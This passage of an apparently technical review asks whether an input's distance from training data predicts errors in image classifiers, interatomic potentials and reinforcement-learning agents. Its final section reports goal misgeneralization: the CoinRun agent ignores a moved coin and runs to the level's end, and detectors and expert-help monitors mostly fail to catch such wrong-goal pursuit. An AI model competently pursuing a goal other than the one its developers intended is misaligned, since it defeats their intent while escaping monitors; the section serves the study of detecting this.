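Evidence from a larger model does support the link between distance and correctness. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) studied CLIP, which learns to match images with captions. They compared each test image with its most similar image in LAION, a collection of hundreds of millions of captioned pictures from the web, measuring similarity as the cosine of the angle between the two images' feature vectors.

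On ImageNet-Sketch, a set of drawings of ImageNet's classes, CLIP correctly classified 35% of the sketches whose closest training image had a similarity of only 0.38. For sketches with a duplicate in the training data, accuracy was 69%.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues then changed the training data to see whether similar images caused the higher accuracy. They removed between 50 and 150 million images from a set of 199 million and retrained CLIP each time. Removing the images most similar to the test set lowered accuracy much faster than removing the same number at random. Removing the 100 million least similar images did not lower accuracy.

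However, those cuts were very large. A more precise experiment removed only the LAION images that were closer to a test image than anything in ImageNet's training set. CLIP's accuracy fell on some test sets but remained high overall. Similarity therefore helps predict which images CLIP gets right, but close matches in the training data do not explain most of its accuracy.

Guo and colleagues found a similar pattern for gradient similarity in a much smaller experiment. They trained a network on handwritten digits and tested it on 100 printed ones. Accuracy tended to be higher for the digits whose gradients were more similar to those of the training images.

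### Benchmarks that score errors

A useful warning score must do better than the classifier's own confidence, which costs nothing extra to compute. The 2022 benchmark of Jaeger and colleagues, called FD-Shifts, tests this by judging every score on the same task, which is to find the classifier's wrong answers. They trained classifiers on six image collections, including wildlife photographs, tissue slides and house numbers. Depending on the collection, the test images came from several sources:

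- the same distribution as the training images;
- unseen subclasses of the training classes;
- corrupted versions of familiar images, with 15 types of corruption at five strengths;
- entirely new classes, for which every answer is wrong.

The tests with new classes excluded the classifier's mistakes on familiar images, so that the result would reflect only how well a score detected images from the new classes.

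Their metric is the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), which is the error rate among accepted images averaged over all thresholds. In the first section's example, the five inputs had distances of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9, and the classifier got those at 0.4 and 0.9 wrong. Accepting them one at a time in order of increasing distance gives error rates of 0, 0, ⅓, ¼ and ⅖, so the AURC is about 0.20, compared with 0.13 for a perfect ranking.

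The benchmark compared softmax confidence with variants that average over random changes to the network, with methods that train the network to estimate its own reliability, and with Mahalanobis distance. The table gives the AURC, as a percentage, for a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet and then trained on CIFAR-100:

| Test images | Softmax confidence | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
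| Same distribution | 1.4% | 2.1% |
| Unseen subclasses | 7.0% | 15.8% |
| Corrupted images | 6.9% | 8.3% |
| New classes from CIFAR-10 | 23.8% | 21.9% |
| New classes from TinyImageNet | 25.5% | 22.2% |
| House numbers | 45.6% | 47.0% |

Across all six collections, softmax confidence beat Mahalanobis distance on every test without new classes. Mahalanobis distance led on most of the tests with new classes. No method in the benchmark consistently beat softmax confidence across the different kinds of test.

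Jaeger and colleagues also found a numerical error that may have made softmax look worse in earlier comparisons. When a classifier is very confident, the usual 32-bit arithmetic rounds many of its probabilities to exactly 1, so those images get the same confidence score. For the vision transformer on CIFAR-10, switching to 64-bit precision raised the AUROC for finding misclassified images from 0.859 to 0.949.

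FD-Shifts tested only one measure of position. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) applied the FD-Shifts protocol to 22 scores, half of them computed from features. Scores based on the classifier's probabilities were again the best at finding errors on familiar classes, for both convolutional networks and vision transformers. For new classes, the best scores depended on the network and the size of the shift. With convolutional networks, scores based on the geometry of the features became more competitive as the new images became less similar to the training data.

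Normalizing the features did little to change this. The normalized Mahalanobis distance beat the ordinary version in 93% of comparisons on one convolutional network and 61% on vision transformers, but it was rarely among the best scores.

Medical images gave a similar result. Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker (2022), in *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification*, tested nine confidence scores on six data sets, from chest X-rays to photographs of the retina. None consistently beat softmax confidence, and this held when they changed the network's architecture.

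One of the nine scores, TrustScore, uses position. It divides an image's distance to the nearest training image of any other class by its distance to the nearest one of the predicted class, so a low value suggests a mistake. TrustScore worked well on some data sets but did much worse than softmax on kidney cells and chest X-rays, where the classes overlapped more in feature space. Even the better scores missed many errors at a threshold that flagged 20% of correct answers.

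*When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) reviews later work and broadly agrees that more elaborate scores rarely beat simple ones at finding errors.

### Why a score can detect new data sets and miss errors

Many mistakes on familiar images happen near the boundary between two classes, and that boundary can run through the middle of the training data. Suppose two equally common classes follow Gaussians with a standard deviation of 1, with means at −2 and 2 along one feature and equal means along the other 511.

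An image at 0 on the first feature is equally likely to belong to either class, so the classifier has a 50% chance of being wrong. An image at 5 almost certainly belongs to the second class. But along this feature the first image is 2 from the nearest class mean and the second is 3 away, so judging risk by distance would wrongly rank the second image as riskier.

Variation in the other 511 features almost completely hides whether an image is on the boundary. An ordinary image's squared distance from its class mean averages 512, with a standard deviation of 32. An image on the boundary averages 515, so its distance is larger than an ordinary image's only about 53% of the time. But if every feature shifts by one standard deviation, the same distance can be used to detect the new data set almost perfectly.

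Softmax confidence, by contrast, depends only on the first feature in this example, so it identifies the image on the boundary but cannot detect a shift in the other 511 features.

Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, measured how well such scores find errors in current ImageNet classifiers. Their test images were corrupted photographs, drawings and other renditions of familiar classes, and natural photographs that classifiers find hard. The table gives the AUROC for finding errors, averaged over 77 sets of shifted images:

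| Score | ViT-B/16 | ConvNeXt-B | EfficientNet-B4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.854 | 0.853 | 0.832 |
| k-nearest-neighbour distance | 0.494 | 0.525 | 0.684 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.423 | 0.807 | 0.776 |
| Mahalanobis distance, normalized | 0.456 | 0.802 | 0.786 |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 0.504 | 0.822 | 0.802 |
| TrustScore | 0.826 | 0.836 | 0.807 |

On ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, nearest-neighbour distance was no better than chance at predicting mistakes, and Mahalanobis distance tended to be larger for correct answers than for errors. By contrast, *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports an average AUROC of 0.922 for nearest-neighbour distance at separating ImageNet from four other data sets. That test used a different transformer, DINOv2, so the comparison only suggests how large the gap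 between the two tasks is. But Krumpl and colleagues found a gap in the same direction when they ran both tasks on the same networks.

TrustScore did best among the position-based scores in the table. It compares an image's distance from the predicted class with its distance from the nearest other class, so it reflects how close the image is to the boundary between them. In the example above, the image at 0 is equally far from both class means, while the image at 5 is more than twice as far from one as from the other.

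### What distance adds to confidence

Shin and Kim also asked whether distance contains information about errors that softmax confidence lacks. They found that most of the useful information in distance concerns how well the classes are separated, which the classifier's confidence already reflects. For example, measuring distance within the predicted class instead of across all classes raised the AUROC on ViT-B/16 by 5.6 percentage points when they used distance alone, but by only about 0.2 points when they combined distance with confidence.

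Their method, CANARY, therefore removes the main directions of variation before measuring distance:

1. Find the 512 directions in which the features of correctly classified training images vary most, and remove them from every feature vector.
2. In what remains, measure the distance from the new image to its 100th nearest neighbour among training images of the predicted class.
3. Convert this distance and the softmax confidence into percentiles, using correctly classified validation images.
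4. Add the logarithms of the two percentiles, with weights chosen on the validation images.

The best weight on softmax confidence was between 0.70 and 0.95, depending on the network. The combined score raised the average AUROC from 0.854 to 0.855 on ViT-B/16, from 0.853 to 0.858 on ConvNeXt-B and from 0.832 to 0.841 on EfficientNet-B4. It matched or beat softmax confidence in 379 of 385 tests across five networks, and in the other six it fell short by at most 0.0002.

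Gains were larger where softmax confidence was worse at finding errors. Shin and Kim checked this with two versions of ViT-B/16 that differed only in their final training. The version whose confidence was less informative gained 0.42 points, and the other gained 0.08. Position therefore adds some information about errors, but much less than its results on detection benchmarks suggest.

CANARY still misses confident errors on images that look typical of the wrong class in every direction it measures.

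### Deployed systems

All these tests used research data sets. No study on arXiv, the field's main preprint server, appears to have compared a deployed system's novelty scores with its later errors, though clinical journals or company records may contain such a comparison.

Two studies of medical products come close to testing whether position predicts mistakes. *Multi-Site Real-World Performance of Commercial AI for Pulmonary and Incidental Pulmonary Embolism* (2026) examined a commercial system that looks for blood clots in the lungs. It identified the imaging features most strongly associated with missed clots across all the patients studied, but it analyzed known errors and did not test a score that could warn of them in advance. It also cites a 2025 meta-analysis of similar products, in which average specificity, the share of clot-free scans correctly cleared, fell from 0.94 in internal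 validation to 0.88 on outside data.

*Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI* (2025) describes a monitor that estimates, for each case, how far doctors can trust a product that detects bleeding in the brain. The monitor uses an ensemble of models instead of a distance from the training data, and it works without access to the product's internal components. Hospitals usually lack this access, so they could not compute a distance in the product's own feature space.

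## Atoms and materials, where position is compared with measured error

In simulations of atoms, researchers can compute the reference answer for any input. A machine-learned interatomic potential uses the positions of a set of atoms to predict their total energy and the force on each atom. Its training labels come from quantum-mechanical calculations, usually density functional theory (DFT), and the same calculation can label any test structure. DFT is itself an approximation to nature, but the potential is trained to reproduce it, so researchers can measure the potential's error against DFT at every test point. The potential is useful because it requires much less computation than these calculations. Podryabinkin and Shapeev (2016), in *Active Learning of Linearly Parametrized Interatomic Potentials*, note that quantum-mechanical models can typically handle only hundreds of atoms for hundreds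 of picoseconds.

Most potentials add up a contribution from each atom, which depends on how its neighbours are arranged within a cut-off distance. A vector of features describes this arrangement, called the atom's environment, and gives the atom a position in feature space. Each atom also has a measured force error, so a test set of 28,000 structures can supply more than half a million comparisons, although atoms in the same structure are not independent.

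### Density around an atom's environment

Zeni, Anelli and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring the robust extrapolation of high-dimensional machine learning potentials*, ran the hull test on three datasets. The first used liquid water for training and 54 phases of ice for testing. The second contained crystals of six elements, split at random into training and test structures. The third covered a flat cluster of 13 gold atoms at five temperatures.

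They described each environment by its leading principal components, the directions in which the features vary most. Every test environment was inside the training hull with two components, but almost none were with 10 to 20, even for the random split. For four of the six elements, some environments stayed inside, but these were practically identical to training environments, because atoms in different samples of a crystal can have the same surroundings.

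Zeni and colleagues trained ridge regressions on increasing numbers of components. The models reached their best accuracy only with so many components that most test environments were outside the hull. Bonnasse-Gahot's defence of the hull, that networks really work in a few dimensions, therefore fails here.

To explain this accuracy, they estimated how densely the training data fill the space around each test environment:

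1. Estimate the intrinsic dimension $d$ from the ratio of each point's distances to its second and first nearest neighbours. The share of points whose ratio exceeds $t$ is $t^{-d}$. If $d = 2$, a quarter of the points have a second neighbour more than twice as far away as the first, but if $d = 10$, only about one in 1,000 do.
2. Starting from the test environment, include more and more training neighbours until the density there clearly differs from the density around the next neighbour. Call the resulting number $k^*$.
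3. Divide by the volume that these neighbours occupy:

$$\rho = \frac{k^* - 1}{M V^*}, \qquad V^* = \omega_d\, r^d$$

Here $M$ is the number of training environments, $r$ is the distance to the $k^*$-th neighbour, and $\omega_d$ is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in $d$ dimensions. Taking logarithms gives

$$-\log \rho = d \log r - \log(k^* - 1) + \text{constant}.$$

If $k^*$ were the same everywhere, this score would rank environments exactly as the k-nearest-neighbour distance does, for any intrinsic dimension $d$. When $k^*$ varies, $d$ determines how much a larger radius offsets a larger number of neighbours.

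The average force error rose as the density fell in all the systems tested, six elements and the gold cluster. The distance to the nearest training environment predicted the error about as well as the density did, and so did the disagreement among five ridge regressions, each trained on a random 80% of the training data. None of these scores was precise, since the errors among environments with similar scores had a standard deviation of about half their average. A kernel density estimate, which ignores the intrinsic dimension, did worse.

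These models were ridge regressions on fixed features, for which theory already links position to error through leverage. Zeni and colleagues also found that the density depended on the choice of features, and that its exact relation to error varied with the system and the model. The same density could therefore correspond to a small error in copper and a larger one in silicon.

### Leaving out elements and crystal symmetries

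Researchers often test a materials model by removing a whole chemical or structural group from the training data. *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials* (Li, Rubungo and colleagues, 2024) reports more than 700 such tests on three databases of computed materials. Each test left out all materials that contain a given element, contain any element from a given row or column of the periodic table, or have a given crystal symmetry. The models then predicted the formation energy of the missing materials, which is their energy relative to the pure elements.

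Accuracy was measured by $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always predicting the test set's average. On the Materials Project database, a graph network had an $R^2$ above 0.95 in 85% of the tests that left out an element. XGBoost, a much simpler method based on decision trees, did so in 68%. The graph network exceeded 0.95 in every test that left out a space group, a detailed class of crystal symmetry.

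The graph network can do this partly because it describes each element by properties such as its electronegativity and its place in the periodic table. The properties of an element absent from training can then fall between those of elements in the training data. A language model given text descriptions of the crystals, with each element as a separate token, did worst in most of the tests that left out an element.

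Li, Rubungo and colleagues compressed a trained model's features to two dimensions with UMAP, a method that tries to keep neighbours together, to see which missing materials were really unfamiliar. They then estimated the density of the training data at each test material and called the material covered if the density was above a fixed threshold.

With magnesium left out, the training data covered 76% of the magnesium compounds, and $R^2$ was much lower for the rest. With oxygen left out, 87% of the oxygen compounds were uncovered. $R^2$ was near 0 for these and above 0.9 for the covered ones. Hydrogen was also hard. In the largest database, training data covered only 13% of the hydrogen compounds, for which $R^2$ was 0.8. By contrast, training data with at most four elements covered 92% of materials with five or more, although an earlier study had presented success on such materials as an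 emergent ability of large models.

These figures are less exact than they look for two reasons. A two-dimensional picture can misrepresent distances, as the hull results of Zeni and colleagues show. $R^2$ also depends on how widely the true energies vary within a group, so two groups with the same average error can have different $R^2$ values. The average error tended to fall as density rose, but density did not closely track individual errors.

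More training data helped only where the data already gave good coverage. For materials with five or more elements, the error fell steadily as the training set grew. For fluorine compounds, increasing the training set from 100 to 100,000 fluorine-free materials made poor predictions worse. For hydrogen compounds in the largest database, increasing it from 10,000 to a million materials raised the average error fivefold. The model's errors were centred near zero with the smaller set, but it increasingly overestimated the energies as the set grew. Li, Rubungo and colleagues attribute the increase to overfitting to the training domain but leave the root cause open.

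The models could still be useful for these elements. The graph network's predictions had a correlation of 0.7 with the true energies when hydrogen was left out, and 0.9 when oxygen was left out. Much of the error was therefore a systematic offset that a simple correction might remove. Density could flag these compounds as risky, but it could not show whether the predictions were too high or too low.

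### The extrapolation grade

Podryabinkin and Shapeev introduced the extrapolation grade to flag extrapolation while a simulation is running, before anyone runs a DFT calculation. Their potentials are linear in $m$ features, so the energy of a structure $x$ is $E(x) = \sum_j \theta_j b_j(x)$, where $b_j(x)$ are the features and $\theta_j$ the learned weights.

The method selects $m$ training structures whose feature vectors span the largest volume, and calls them the active set. Stacking these vectors as the rows of a matrix $A$, it writes the features of a new structure as a combination of those rows:

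$$C = b(x)\, A^{-1}, \qquad \gamma(x) = \max_k |C_k|$$

The grade is $\gamma$. Because the potential is linear, the predicted energy is the same combination of the potential's energies for the active set, $E(x) = \sum_k C_k E(x^{(k)})$. Each $|C_k|$ is also the factor by which the volume would change if the new structure replaced the $k$-th member. A grade of at most 1 therefore means that no such replacement would enlarge the volume, and Podryabinkin and Shapeev call this interpolation. (The sum of the squared coefficients is the structure's leverage, computed from the active set alone.)

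In the triangle example, with the coordinates as features, the active set is (4, 0) and (0, 4). The point (3, 3) is outside the hull but has coefficients of ¾ and ¾, so its grade is 0.75. The point (5, 0) has a grade of 1.25. The coefficients may be negative and need not sum to one, so the accepted region is much larger than the hull. It includes (−3, −3), which is far from all three training points.

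The larger region keeps the grade informative in high dimensions. Suppose the active set has the largest possible volume and a new input comes from the same distribution as the $n$ training points. Its grade exceeds 1 only if it would belong to the largest-volume set chosen from all $n + 1$ points. Each point is equally likely to belong to that set, so the chance of a grade above 1 is at most $m/(n+1)$. With 512 features and 50,000 training points, this is about 1%, even though the new input is almost certainly outside the hull. Practical algorithms stop at an active set whose volume no single replacement would increase much, so the bound is only approximate for them.

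During a simulation, a program computes the grade for each new structure. If the grade exceeds a threshold, the program requests a DFT calculation, adds the result to the training data and refits the potential. *The MLIP package* (2020) describes software for this procedure and estimates that it can replace months of manual work with hours of computing. Grading each atom's environment separately makes the test more sensitive, according to *Small-Cell-Based Fast Active Learning of Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (2025).

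Lysogorskiy, Bochkarev and colleagues (2022), in *Active learning strategies for atomic cluster expansion models*, compared the grade with measured error. They trained a copper potential on fairly low-energy structures and tested it on a much larger and more varied collection. No structure with a small grade had a large error. Some structures with large grades had small errors, and errors stayed reasonably small up to grades of about 10. Disagreement among an ensemble of potentials identified the risky structures equally well but needed more computation.

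### A grade computed from a network's features

Newer potentials are large neural networks that cover much of the periodic table, and training several of them for an ensemble is expensive. In October 2026, Lysogorskiy, Bochkarev and Drautz (2026), in *A latent-space extrapolation grade built into graph atomic cluster expansion foundation potentials*, adapted the grade to a network of this kind. All three hold equity in a company that sells services for these potentials. Their method has four steps:

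1. Take the 7,194 features that the network computes for an atom, divide them by the length of the whole vector, and compress them to 128 numbers with a fixed random projection. Append the logarithms of the original lengths of the vector and its two blocks.
2. Group the training atoms of each element into clusters, and compute each cluster's mean and covariance.
3. For a new atom, find the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest cluster of the same element.
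4. Divide it by that cluster's threshold, which is the median distance of its training atoms plus three standard deviations, estimated in a way that resists outliers.

A grade of 1 thus marks the upper tail of the training distances for every element. Since the force on an atom also depends on its neighbours' environments, they tested the grade averaged over the atom and its neighbours as well.

For a controlled comparison, they trained three networks on the same 30,000 structures from OMat24, a large collection of inorganic materials, starting from different random weights. They measured force errors on held-out OMat24 structures and on SMAX, a collection that includes more extreme arrangements. The table gives the Spearman correlation between each score and the force error, which is 1 if the two rank atoms in the same order and about 0 if the rankings are unrelated:

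| Score | OMat24, atom alone | OMat24, neighbours averaged | SMAX, atom alone | SMAX, neighbours averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New grade | 0.376 | 0.497 | 0.539 | 0.617 |
| New grade, last hidden layer only | 0.184 | 0.327 | 0.468 | 0.590 |
| Active-set grade, one set per cluster | 0.284 | 0.433 | 0.514 | 0.607 |
| Active-set grade, one set per element | 0.178 | 0.295 | 0.444 | 0.539 |
| Disagreement among three networks | 0.722 | 0.688 | 0.846 | 0.803 |

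The grade predicted error better on SMAX, which is outside the training domain, partly because SMAX atoms span a wider range of grades. On OMat24, 87% of atoms had grades below 1, and within that range the median error only doubled, from about 0.14 to 0.27 electronvolts per ångström (eV/Å). On SMAX, the share of atoms with errors above 1 eV/Å rose from 2.5% at grades below 0.5 to 65% at grades above 5.

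The same grade can also mean different risks. Among atoms with grades between 0.75 and 1, 6% on OMat24 and 19.5% on SMAX had errors above 1 eV/Å. The threshold describes the distribution of training distances, so turning a grade into a probability of error requires labelled examples from the intended use.

In full-sized networks, the grade depended on the training data. The averaged grade flagged 28.9% of SMAX atoms for a network trained on OMat24, but only 3.0% for a network of the same design whose training data also included SMAX. The first network's average force error was 8.4 eV/Å on its flagged atoms, a figure raised by some extreme cases, and 0.123 eV/Å on the rest.

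On a materials-discovery benchmark close to the training data, rejecting the 20% of structures with grades above 1 reduced the average energy error only slightly, from 17.7 to 16.3 thousandths of an electronvolt per atom. As with image classifiers, position was better at detecting large departures from the training data than at ranking ordinary inputs.

Lysogorskiy and colleagues tested whether filling sparse regions reduces error there, using aluminium. They started with a potential trained on 50 structures and added 200 more, either from an ordinary simulation or from one steered towards high grades. A larger network supplied the labels instead of DFT. On liquid aluminium, the steered data gave a force error of 0.018 eV/Å, compared with 0.038 for the ordinary data. Below about 700 kelvin, the ordinary data gave slightly better results because they covered that range more densely. The steered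 structures came from regions where the potential lacked data, unlike the extra materials in the hydrogen test.

### Why the choice of features matters

The last hidden layer, a common choice for such scores, did poorly in this network because it depends on only 17 numbers per atom. An environment with seven or more neighbours can vary in more than 17 independent ways, so different environments can have nearly the same features, a problem called feature collapse. Lysogorskiy and colleagues constructed two arrangements of 50 neighbours whose features agreed to about one part in a billion, although their atoms were typically 5.9 ångströms apart after the best alignment.

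A regularised form of leverage on this layer had almost no correlation with force error (−0.05 on OMat24 and 0.11 on SMAX). Numerical problems may have contributed, since computing it requires inverting a matrix that was close to singular. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that leverage works in any layer whose output is linear.

Compressing the 7,194 features without first dividing by their length gave slightly higher correlations than the chosen method, up to 0.654. But this version did not detect when atoms moved too far apart, because the features shrink towards zero as neighbours leave the cut-off distance, and zero lay inside the broad training distribution. The new grade can detect the missing neighbours because it keeps the length as a separate feature, whereas Mahalanobis++ handles a similar problem in image classifiers by discarding the length.

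### Density and ensembles

Ensemble disagreement measures how much training leaves a prediction undetermined, while an input's position relative to the training data is only an indirect sign of this. In Zeni and colleagues' ridge regressions, density and ensemble disagreement performed about equally. One likely reason is that a linear model's sensitivity to its training sample depends largely on leverage, so both scores reflect position. Neural networks that start from different random weights can also learn different features, and distance in one network's feature space cannot measure that difference.

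In the 2026 comparison, the ensemble was much better than the new grade at detecting force errors above 1 eV/Å. The ensemble had an AUROC of 0.940 on OMat24 and 0.922 on SMAX, while the grade reached 0.763 and 0.775. Averaging over neighbours raised the grade's scores to 0.843 and 0.814. But computing the grade added at most about 6% to a simulation's running time, while the ensemble required three networks.

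In *Uncertainty in the era of machine learning for atomistic modeling*, Grasselli, Chong and colleagues (2025) review evidence that ensembles of neural potentials can be overconfident and need calibration for each system. They also describe a comparison in which no method was best in every case, though ensembles were more reliable overall than scores from a single network. If all members of an ensemble make the same mistake, as the models did when they overestimated the energies of hydrogen compounds, comparing their predictions won't reveal it.

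### What carries over to other networks

Computing distances within clusters and setting a threshold from training distances require nothing specific to atoms, and feature collapse is a risk in any network. The comparison with ensembles may apply less directly to classifiers, because they already output a confidence. An ordinary potential outputs only energies and forces, so a measure that correlates modestly with error is more useful for a potential than for a classifier.

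Potentials also have structure that makes position easier to measure. Their features build in physical symmetries, so rotating a crystal does not make it look new. Atomic structures divide into parts more neatly than most images and text do. A potential's prediction is a sum over small neighbourhoods, so a program can locate an unfamiliar defect inside an otherwise familiar crystal.

The smoothness of the target matters most, and energy usually changes gradually as atoms move. Grasselli and colleagues point out that scores based only on the inputs don't account for how rough the target is. In drug discovery, models are less accurate because of "activity cliffs", pairs of molecules with similar structures but very different effects. A class label also changes abruptly at every boundary between classes.

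## Reinforcement-learning agents that learned the wrong goal

The CoinRun agent that Langosco and colleagues trained was the original example of goal misgeneralization. The agent starts at the left end of a level, dodges monsters and obstacles, and gets its only reward, 10 points, for reaching a coin. In training, the coin is always at the right end, next to a wall. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin somewhere else, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

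The training levels had many different layouts, so the agent had learned to handle new obstacles, but the coin was always at the end. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels made the failure much rarer.

The agent's network had two outputs, an "actor" that chose the actions and a "critic" that estimated the reward to come. Across 950 images, the critic's estimate was much higher near the end of a level than elsewhere, and a coin made no discernible difference to it. The actor and the critic had also learned different wrong goals. When Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable, the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there, even though the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall.

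### Asking an expert for help

A detector that recognised the misplaced coin as unfamiliar could warn of this failure before the agent passed the coin. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, tested several scores for this purpose:

1. They trained an agent on levels with the coin at the right end.
2. They trained a second agent on levels with the coin in random places, to serve as the expert.
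3. They ran the first agent on 1,000 levels with randomly placed coins. Whenever a score crossed its threshold, the expert chose the action for that step.
4. They repeated this with many thresholds and compared the scores at equal rates of asking for help.

Five of the scores measured uncertainty about the next action, such as the probability of the agent's most likely action. The agent did better with each of the five than it did without help, and the five worked about equally well. But the agent mostly asked for help when it had reached the right-hand wall and found no coin there, and rarely when it met the coin in the middle of the level.

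Trinh and colleagues therefore turned to an anomaly detector called Deep SVDD (deep support vector data description). It trains a separate network $\psi$ to map the training inputs as close as possible to a fixed point $c$, and scores a new input by its distance from that point:

$$s(x) = \lVert \psi(x) - c \rVert^2$$

This detector, like Mahalanobis distance, measures how far an input is from a centre, but in a space that it learns. Trinh and colleagues gave it either the raw image or the agent's features from the layer before the output. On raw images it barely beat the uncertainty scores. They suggest this is because the coin covers too few pixels compared with the background, the ground and the monsters. The same dilution occurred in the 512-dimensional Gaussian, where a large shift in one coordinate hardly changed an input's depth.

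The detector did better on the agent's features, but only about as well as asking the expert for help with a fixed probability at every step. Its requests came throughout the level and had no apparent connection with the misplaced coin. Random requests probably work because some of them come early, when the expert can still steer the agent to the coin. Without the comparison to random requests, the detector's gain in reward would have looked like evidence that it recognised the problem.

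To find out how much better a score could do, Trinh and colleagues trained two helpers on the test levels themselves, which would be impossible in most real uses. Each helper learned by reinforcement when to use the agent's action and when to use the expert's. One received the image and the other received the agent's features. Both did far better than every other method, and even better than the expert playing alone. The table gives the share of steps on which each helper asked:

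| Helper's input | Coin visible | Coin not visible |
|---|---|---|
| Raw image | 11.4% | 0% |
| Agent's features | 6.1% | 13.4% |

The image-based helper had learned to react to the coin. The feature-based helper called on the expert mainly near ledges, where the expert's jumps often led to the coin anyway. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's features do not represent the coin, because in training the agent could earn full reward without detecting it. This would be an extreme form of the feature collapse that affects classifiers, and no detector that used only those features could recognise the misplaced coin.

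The evidence for this explanation is indirect. A helper may fail to use information that the features do contain, and the original CoinRun agent missed the coin somewhat less often than an agent that could not see it would. A more direct test would be to train a simple classifier to predict from the features whether the coin is present.

### Novelty scores on other agents and on robots

CoinRun is only one game, so asking the expert for help at random might have done well there by luck. Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, repeated the comparison in 19 environments, including mazes, video games and simulated robot arms. They subtracted a penalty from the reward each time the agent used the expert, and combined the results across several penalty sizes. No method came first in more than 3 of the 19 environments, and asking at random was again among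 the strongest methods. Scores based on the agent's action probabilities did significantly better than Deep SVDD in 10 environments.

These environments mostly differ from the training environments in difficulty, maze size or the colour of objects, so they test whether an agent becomes incompetent more than whether it pursues the wrong goal. The comparison also included only one anomaly detector, Deep SVDD, so it doesn't show how well nearest-neighbour or Mahalanobis distance would have worked.

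Tests on robots do include those distances. A vision-language-action model turns camera images and a written instruction into a robot's movements. *SAFE* (2025) compared several scores by how well they separated failed attempts at a task from successful ones. It fitted the detectors to recorded attempts at some tasks and tested them on new attempts at the same tasks and at others. The table gives the AUROC, averaged over four combinations of model and simulated benchmark:

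| Score | Seen tasks | Unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.803 | 0.675 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance, Euclidean | 0.809 | 0.696 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance, cosine | 0.813 | 0.739 |
| Variation among ten sampled actions | 0.713 | 0.708 |
| SAFE, a small network trained on successes and failures | 0.814 | 0.780 |

Distance did almost as well on seen tasks as a detector trained on labelled failures, but it lost much of its advantage on unseen tasks. In the worst case, the score for Mahalanobis distance fell from 0.884 to 0.528, close to chance. A new task shifts the features even when the robot performs it correctly, so a large distance can reflect novelty rather than failure.

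The good results on seen tasks may come partly from detecting mistakes after they happen. In one example from *SAFE*, the features of a failing attempt looked normal until the robot dropped a pot, then moved into a region typical of failures. A score can detect that change without predicting the drop, much as the CoinRun agent became uncertain only at the far wall.

Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-FAIL*, measure both whether an alarm is right and how early it comes. Their first score is a Mahalanobis distance from the features of the data used to fine-tune the robot's model. The model plans several actions at a time, and the score is the largest distance over the planned steps. Many of these models generate actions from random noise, which also affects the features, so the method uses the same noise for every input.

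Their second score does not measure position. The robot carries out only the first part of each plan before making a new one, so consecutive plans overlap. The score measures how much they disagree where they overlap, relative to the robot's speed. On real robots, each score won on some tasks. The table gives results for one model as the area under the precision-recall curve, which is high if a detector catches most failures with few false alarms:

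| Task | Mahalanobis distance | Disagreement between plans | Alarm if either is high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| Drawer | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| Cups | 0.78 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| Kitchen | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Other papers on robots differ on how closely unfamiliarity corresponds to failure. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025) relies on failed attempts being out-of-distribution, since robots that learn by imitation usually train only on successful demonstrations. But a harmless change in the scene is also out-of-distribution. *Failure Identification in Imitation Learning Via Statistical and Semantic Filtering* (2026) therefore passes each anomaly to a vision-language model, which discards those that do not threaten the task.

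Studies also differ on whether to use images or features. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) holds that anomalies in a robot policy's own features indicate failure better than anomalies in the raw observations. But Danesh and colleagues found that helpers trained with access to the test environments did better with raw observations in 15 of 19 environments. These findings are compatible because a helper that learns from reward can find the few pixels that matter, while a detector without that guidance weights irrelevant background changes as heavily as relevant ones.

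Neither *SAFE* nor Seligmann and colleagues tested a case where a wrong goal matches the intended one during training. A robot that smoothly fetched the wrong object would make consistent plans, so measuring disagreement between its plans would not detect the mistake.

### Why familiarity cannot identify a goal

Better features would help an agent notice the misplaced coin, but they would not reveal which goal the agent had learned. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* defines this problem precisely. A training environment is ambiguous between two goals if exactly the same policies (rules for choosing actions) are optimal for both under every distribution of situations used in training. In CoinRun, "reach the coin" and "reach the right end" are ambiguous in this sense because any route that achieves one goal in training also achieves the other.

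Suppose that under some other distribution, every policy that is best for the wrong goal does very badly on the intended one. Suppose also that the training method may return any agent that is optimal in training. The method may then return an agent that competently pursues the wrong goal in the new situations, because an agent that always pursues the wrong goal is optimal in training.

A familiarity score computed from raw images can't distinguish an agent that learned the intended goal from one that didn't. Suppose agents A and B train on the same levels, but A learns to reach the coin and B learns to run to the right. When the coin moves, A succeeds and B fails, but the score is the same for both because they receive the same images.

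Scores in feature space can differ between the two agents, but a detector that uses them may flag agent A, which acts correctly, and miss agent B, which fails. Agent A needs features that track the coin, so moving the coin could make its features unusual. If B's features do not represent the coin, they stay ordinary when it moves.

The theorem shows only that an agent can learn the wrong goal. It assumes that training does not distinguish between agents that perform equally well, whereas real training methods tend to produce some goals more than others. It also assumes that the goals coincide perfectly throughout training. Developers can therefore try to include training levels where the goals differ, or try to predict which goal a method will tend to produce.

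### How many distinguishing levels training needs

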